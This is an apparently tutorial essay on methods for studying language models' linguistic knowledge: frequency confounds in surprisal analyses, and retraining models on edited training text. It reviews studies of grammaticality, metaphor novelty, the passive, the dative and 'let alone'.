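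Even when the conditions overlap well on a covariate, adjusting for it can remove the effect being tested. If a model's understanding of "The boy tutored the nanny" affects its surprisal only through plausibility, the estimated condition effect will be near zero in a regression that includes plausibility, and a researcher could mistake this for insensitivity to roles. Reporting the estimate with and without plausibility shows how much it depends on the adjustment.

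### A null result for word frequency

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, used a mixed-effects regression to ask whether ungrammatical sentences have a distinctive surprisal. They wrote 50 items and compared an ordinary sentence with four altered versions of each:

| Comparison with "John was craving a glass of cold water" | Ending |
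|---|---|
| Grammatical, less frequent phrase | cold beer |
| Ungrammatical | water cold |
| Pragmatically odd | cold tears |
| Semantically odd | cold laptops |

The study tested whether probability is a proxy for grammaticality, in which case the ungrammatical sentences should have the largest increase in surprisal. In the 2025 version, which used four models, the increase was instead 3.7 to 4.2 bits larger for the semantically odd sentences than for the ungrammatical ones. The same ordering held in the October 2026 revision, which extended the test to eight models. Word frequency was not a significant predictor in any of them (p ≥ 0.176).

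That null result is weak evidence that frequency doesn't matter. At p = 0.176, a 95% interval runs from somewhat below zero to about 2.4 times the estimated effect. Leivada and colleagues give no coefficient for frequency, so a reader can't tell whether the interval includes the full 3.32 bits per Zipf point. The eight models' non-significant results are also not independent confirmations, because all eight processed the same 50 items.

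The 2025 version reports that, in comparisons between phrases like "cold water" and "cold beer", the less frequent phrase had 0.26 to 0.47 bits more surprisal on average. The standard errors were about 0.65 bits, so the confidence intervals extend to roughly 1.7 bits. The data are therefore compatible with an average difference of half a Zipf point between the nouns, which would produce a surprisal difference of 0.9 to 1.7 bits, depending on how much of the frequency gap the context offset. With this standard error, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting an average effect only if the effect is about 1.8 bits or more.

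When frequency and condition are both predictors, the frequency coefficient reflects only variation among items within a condition, and any frequency difference between conditions overlaps with the condition effect. That difference could be considerable. All four comparisons share the same ordinary sentence, so its surprisal cancels, and the contrast between semantic oddness and ungrammaticality amounts to comparing "cold laptops" with "water cold". "Water cold" reuses the original words, while "cold laptops" brings in a new noun. Other items end in words such as "toothache", which is much rarer than the "car" it replaces. A gap of 1.2 Zipf points would produce 4 bits if the context offset none of it. Frequency may not be the main cause of the 4 bits, but a non-significant coefficient doesn't rule it out.

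### What the ordering says about grammar

Leivada and colleagues conclude that probabilities are not a reliable proxy for grammaticality, and that claims about models distinguishing possible from impossible language need a different method. They compare using probabilities this way to diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder with a life-satisfaction questionnaire. If one of two people is known to have the disorder, that person will probably report less satisfaction, but low satisfaction can't identify the disorder in someone chosen at random. They argue that minimal pairs appear to work because the researcher allows only one kind of violation at a time.

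Critics can accept that a model assigns a lower probability to "a glass of cold laptops" than to "a glass of water cold" but reject the conclusion drawn from it. In the framework of Hu and colleagues, "a glass of water cold" is most likely a faulty attempt to write "a glass of cold water", so the two phrases share a message and differ only by an error. "A glass of cold laptops" is a grammatical expression of a message that almost nobody has. Suppose, for illustration, that writers make this word-order error once in 1,000 attempts and mention craving cold laptops 10,000 times less often than craving cold water. The error would then add about 10 bits of surprisal and the rare message about 13, so a model that fully respected English grammar could still assign the laptops phrase a lower probability.

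Both sides therefore agree that the size of a surprisal difference doesn't identify its cause, but they disagree about whether the difference is informative when the researcher has fixed the cause by design. The critics seem to have the better argument here, since a measure can show the effect of a known change even if it can't identify an unknown cause. The ungrammatical pairs in this study, which keep the same words, are a modest example. In the 2025 version, their surprisal differences were at least 7.7 bits larger than those for the less frequent phrases. However, an unfamiliar sequence such as "water cold" could produce that result even if the models had no general knowledge of grammar. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of syntactic violation, and that noun–adjective order is normal in languages such as Spanish, which the models have also seen.

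They call for complementary methods, including analyses of internal representations. Wang and colleagues provide one such analysis. Their grammaticality classifier's scores correlated only weakly with sentence probability, and a classifier trained on English also generally did better than probability in six other languages. This supports the view that probability is a poor measure of grammaticality, but not the stronger suggestion that models don't distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

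### When frequency explains a surprisal effect

A frequency effect can go unnoticed in a study with 50 items. Momen and Zarrieß studied 15,155 metaphorical words in natural English sentences, enough to estimate correlations precisely. Volunteers had rated how novel each metaphor was, and rarer words were rated more novel. The rank correlation between word frequency and novelty was 0.66 when frequency came from a general list and 0.63 when it came from counts in the Pythia models' training data. Surprisal correlated less strongly with novelty in every model, from 0.45 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.31 in the largest.

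Surprisal did best very early in training. From the published correlations, one can also calculate how strongly surprisal relates to novelty among words of equal frequency (a partial correlation), using the counts from the training data:

| Model and training step | Surprisal and novelty | Surprisal and rarity | Surprisal and novelty, frequency held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, step 1 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
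| 70 million parameters, step 128 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 70 million parameters, step 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 70 million parameters, final step (143,000) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 12 billion parameters, final step | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

At step 128, after about 268 million tokens, surprisal was almost a measure of word frequency. A researcher who chose the checkpoint with the highest correlation would pick this one and might conclude that a briefly trained model predicts words in a more human way. Momen and Zarrieß warn against that conclusion. The partial correlations support their warning, since surprisal adds more information beyond frequency at step 1,000 and at the end of training than at step 128.

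Even the correlation of 0.11 at the end of training may be partly spurious. It would disappear if the reliability of the frequency counts were 0.85, and would fall to about 0.05 if it were 0.90. With 15,155 words, a correlation of 0.05 is still highly significant, which is the situation Westfall and Yarkoni describe.

The novelty ratings are imperfect too. "Struggled with it a little" counts as a novel metaphor in this dataset, while a sentence about resistance that comes "in crests" counts as conventional. Random error in the ratings weakens all the correlations and doesn't favour frequency over surprisal. But if the volunteers rated some metaphors as novel just because the word was unfamiliar, frequency would predict the ratings well without explaining what makes a metaphor new. Adjusting for frequency would then improve the analysis of surprisal but not the measure of novelty.

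## Changing the training text to test the cause

Suppose a model prefers "The nanny tutored the boy" to "The boy tutored the nanny." It may have learned this from sentences about nannies teaching children, or from a more general pattern in which adults teach children. Better test sentences can show more precisely what the model prefers, but not which part of the training text the preference came from. Regression can't reliably separate the possible sources either when they nearly always occur together.

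A researcher can separate them by editing the training text and training new models on it. If two models have the same architecture and settings and differ only in their training text, a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the edit.

### The steps

1. State the rival explanations and work out which training sentences each one depends on.
2. Remove or alter the sentences that one explanation needs, and leave the rest alone.
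3. Train a new model from scratch on the edited text. Repeat this with several random seeds, because a model's starting weights also affect its behaviour.
4. Run the same probe on every model.
5. Compare the results with those of a model trained on the full text and a model trained on text that lost the same number of unrelated sentences.

Here are invented results for the nanny and the boy:

| Training text | Advantage of "The nanny tutored the boy" |
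|---|---|
| Full text | 4.0 bits |
| Unrelated sentences removed | 3.8 bits |
| Sentences about nannies teaching removed | 1.5 bits |

Removing the sentences about nannies reduces the preference by 2.3 bits more than removing unrelated sentences does, so the preference depends partly on the sentences about nannies. The other 1.5 bits must come from other parts of the text, or from relevant sentences that the researcher's search missed.

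### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, used this method on a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", which is grammatical although "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun. They trained small models on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person encounters while growing up. They found 2,448 examples of the construction in the collection, in about 0.02% of the utterances.

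A model passed a test item only if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and models trained without any of the 2,448 examples still scored 47%. Models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

To find out where the 47% came from, Misra and Mahowald removed related patterns as well:

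| Additional edit | Example | Utterances affected | Effect on the construction's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "the" or a similar word before adjective, number and noun | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | almost none |
| Remove "a few", "a couple" and similar phrases | a few plums | 55,373 | large fall |
| Remove all plural measures treated as singular, including "a few" | six months is a long time | 62,744 | large fall |
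| Make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | – | 571,874 | large fall |
| Remove unrelated utterances | – | 571,874 | smaller fall than the three above |

They refilled each edited text with other BabyLM sentences, so every model trained on the same number of tokens. The construction seems to draw on more common phrases that treat a plural amount as a single unit. Making adjectives and numbers equally common also lowered the four-word model's scores, so this effect may come from simple word sequences. Removing the measure phrases had little effect on that model.

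The edits affect what a model learns about grammar, but some of the construction's limits involve meaning. People reject "a blue five pencils" because "blue" describes each pencil rather than the group. The models also gave such phrases lower scores, even when their training text contained no examples of the construction.

### Verbs that resist the passive

Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, used edited text to compare an explanation based on frequency with one based on meaning. "The meeting lasted one hour" is fine, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. Linguists have proposed two ways in which people might learn this:

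- Entrenchment: learners often hear "last" in the active and almost never in the passive, and conclude that the passive is wrong.
- Affectedness: the passive suits verbs whose object is changed by the event. Eating an apple changes the apple, but a meeting doesn't change the hour it lasts.

The two are hard to separate in ordinary text, because people rarely use the passive with verbs that leave the object unchanged.

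Leong and Linzen first asked people to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100. The active rating minus the passive rating, which they call the passive drop, averaged 61.9 points for verbs of duration ("last", "take", "require") and 8.9 for ordinary action verbs such as "drop" and "push". Verbs of price, such as "cost", and of similarity, such as "resemble", also resisted the passive. Verbs like "emit" and "benefit", which linguists had listed as resistant, did not differ significantly from the action verbs.

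They then trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and 117 million parameters on 100 million words of web text. A model's passive drop is the log-probability of the active sentence minus that of the passive. Averaged by verb, the models' passive drop correlated with the human passive drop at 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a three-word model. On sentences from an earlier study with 475 verbs, the correlation was only 0.42, partly because that study's human ratings were less reliable.

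### The frequency edit

To test entrenchment, Leong and Linzen gave verbs that work well in the passive the same ratio of active to passive uses as verbs that resist it. For example, they matched "drop" to "last":

| Verb and text | Active uses | Passive uses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| last, original | 723 | 4 | 181 |
| drop, original | 3,288 | 1,143 | 2.9 |
| drop, edited | 3,253 | 18 | 181 |

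They did this for every combination of "carry", "drop", "hit" and "push" with "last", "cost" and "resemble", and trained five models on each of the 12 edited texts. The edited verb's passive drop rose by 2 to 4 points in all 12 cases, and the unedited verbs' passive drop did not change significantly. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the edited verb's passive became about 7 to 55 times less probable relative to its active.

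In 11 of the 12 cases, the edited verb remained less resistant to the passive than the verb it was matched to. The exception was "hit" matched to "resemble", where the passive drop of "resemble" had itself fallen. Leong and Linzen conclude that models must also use other evidence.

That conclusion is plausible, but the edit was weaker than the table suggests. All four "passive" uses of "last" were errors by the parsing software, which misread sentences such as "It's lasted 75 years", so the real number was probably zero. The software also missed about 5% of likely passives in a check. If it missed the same share for "drop", nearly 60 passives would have stayed in the text on top of the 18 kept on purpose, and the real ratio would be closer to 40 than to 181.

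### The meaning edit

Affectedness can't be adjusted directly in a language model, so Leong and Linzen changed the training sentences in which a resistant verb appeared. They replaced the action verb in some active sentences with "last", "cost" or "resemble". In one sentence, a pilot who had dropped a bomb into the water now "lasted it into the water". To keep the resistant verb's frequency the same, they deleted an equal number of its original active sentences.

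| Share of the verb's active sentences replaced | Change in passive drop, edited verbs | Change in passive drop, other verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −2.53 | −0.16 |

The edited verbs became significantly less resistant in both conditions. "Cost" and "resemble" changed consistently, but "last" did not. This may be because "last" usually has no object, as in "benefits that last longer", and the edit applied only to sentences where the verb had an object. Replacing 30% of those sentences changed 16% of all uses of "cost" and 20% of "resemble", but only 4% of "last".

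The passive drop also shrinks when the active sentence becomes less probable, which could instead explain the result. Deleting ordinary sentences about what things cost could lower the probability of "Your book cost thirty dollars" without making its passive more probable. Examining the active and passive scores separately would show whether this happened.

The edit also changes which nouns occur with the verb. In a model trained only on text, changing those nouns is the main way to change what the verb means, so the edit can't fully separate affectedness from collocation.

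In a final experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the training text between 0 and 2,000 times, always in the active voice. The more often it appeared, the larger its passive drop became, as entrenchment predicts. Half the conditions used sentences in which the object is strongly affected, such as "The thief robbed the jewelry store". The other half used sentences in which it is not, such as "The dog feared the sound of thunder".

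The reported effect is the opposite of what affectedness predicts, although the paper presents this experiment as further support for it. The passive drop was larger for the verb in high-affectedness sentences, which means that the verb was less acceptable in the passive. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the two conditions used different test sentences, so it may have nothing to do with what the models learned about the verb. The evidence for affectedness therefore comes from the experiment with "cost", "resemble" and "last".

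### Frequency and meaning together

Leong and Linzen conclude that entrenchment and affectedness contribute independently. The evidence is much stronger for entrenchment, and the lack of a significant interaction (p = 0.645) doesn't prove independence. But their design shows that frequency and meaning can both affect a model's behaviour, so a researcher who finds an effect of frequency still has to estimate how much each contributes.

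Frequency can also reflect meaning, as it may for negative adjectives such as "short". If people avoid the passive of "last" because of what the verb means, a model that learns from the ratio of active to passive uses has learned a consequence of that meaning. But frequency alone doesn't explain the pattern, because "resemble" had the most extreme ratio, with 1,373 active uses and one passive, yet its passive was more acceptable than those of "last" and "cost" in both human ratings and model scores.

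The result can depend on how the training text is edited, so a null result from one edit is weak evidence against an explanation. *Testing learning hypotheses using neural networks by manipulating learning data* (2024), an earlier version of the study, concluded that frequency mattered and meaning did not. It used the verbs "last", "require" and "take", and added new sentences without deleting old ones. This made the verbs more frequent in the active, which should increase their resistance and could hide an effect of meaning. "Last" was the only verb that became less resistant in the 2024 version, but the only one that did not consistently become less resistant in the 2026 version.

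### Other edits that involve meaning

In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) tested what models need to learn verb meanings. Each test pair contrasted a real sentence with a version containing another verb of similar frequency, such as "You can sit out here by me" and "You can try out here by me". In one edited training text, they replaced many of the words around the verbs with others of the same grammatical type and similar frequency, which disrupts collocations but keeps the word order. In another, they shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys the word order but keeps the same words together.

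For models trained on speech to children, shuffling lowered accuracy more than replacing words did, which confirmed a 2025 result by Zhu and colleagues. This suggests that the models learn verb meanings partly from sentence structure. However, shuffling was also the stronger edit, since it could affect almost every sentence, while replacement changed only about 10% of the words in the speech to children. Models trained on shuffled text may also do badly on any normal sentence, and some pairs can be solved by grammar. In one pair, for example, "try" doesn't fit the structure of the sentence.

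Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, studied the choice between "I gave the dog a bone" and "I gave a bone to the dog". People tend to put shorter phrases before longer ones, and living things before objects. After the researchers removed all sentences of both forms from the training text, the models still tended to put shorter phrases first, but the correlation between relative length and the choice of form weakened from −0.43 to −0.24. The correlation almost disappeared (0.03) when the researchers reversed the order in every example in the training text.

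The results for living things, the part of the study that concerns meaning, were less clear. Even when trained on the full text, the models had no significant general preference for putting living things first. They preferred different orders with different verbs, such as "write me a letter" but "leave it to me", and these preferences were similar in models trained without the relevant sentences.

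Editing the training text can't show where a model's knowledge came from if the model never had that knowledge. Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, trained models on BabyLM, which contains fewer than 300 examples of "let alone". After "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate", a model should expect the red crate to be heavier. A model passed an item only if it was right both for this order and with the colours swapped, so guessing would score 25%.

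Models trained on the full text scored 4.9% on the test of meaning. A fixed preference for one colour would produce such a low score. Removing "let alone" and similar phrases from the training text left the score below chance, at 9.3%, so the edit can't show how models learn the meaning. It was more useful for studying grammar, because models trained without the phrases still scored 92% to 98% on three grammatical restrictions, which they must have learned from other sentences.

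### Limits of retraining

Each change to the training text requires training new models. Leong and Linzen report training 125 models for the experiments with existing verbs, each taking two days, although the design they describe would need 180. In a smaller study, Scivetti and colleagues completed 12 training runs in about 100 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

Searches also miss relevant sentences. Yao and colleagues found one example like "gave the dog a bone" in a random sample of 4,000 sentences that were supposed to contain none. That rate implies about 2,250 in the whole text, so they added the same number of examples with the opposite order to offset them. Heavily editing the text can make a model worse at everything, so they also checked how well each model predicted new sentences (reordered in the same way for models trained on reordered text).

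Even if a search finds every direct example of a construction, removing them leaves indirect evidence in the training text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that models lost little accuracy on a wide range of grammatical tests after training without the constructions being tested. This shows that the models can generalise from other sentences, but it does not show which sentences they rely on. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports no consistent effect of removing direct evidence, and notes that removal also changes the proportions of the remaining text. For example, when most ordinary questions are removed, questions with "wanna" make up a larger share of what is left.

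The results may not apply to large models, which train on far more text and may learn things that small models can't. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on the "let alone" test that the small models failed, although it answered a prompt while they were scored by probability. Retraining a model of that size for each edit is impractical. It may be more practical to continue training an existing open model on sentences that contain invented words. The model would not have seen those words before, though it would already have learned a lot about similar ones.

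### Counting instead of retraining

When a model's training text is public, a researcher can count the relevant sentences without training a new model. In Leong and Linzen's text, the logarithm of a verb's active-to-passive ratio correlated at 0.62 with people's passive drop. This is consistent with entrenchment but doesn't show that the ratio causes the drop, because affectedness also varies with the ratio. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training has the same weakness.

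Another option is to use influence functions, which can estimate without retraining the model how much individual training examples contributed to a prediction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies them to grammatical generalisation.

Counts are most useful for deciding which edits are worth making. Before retraining, a researcher can check whether the counts predict the model's scores across many words, and whether enough words are exceptions to the usual link between frequency and meaning. The researcher should also read a sample of the counted sentences, which would have made it easy to catch the four wrongly counted as passives of "last".
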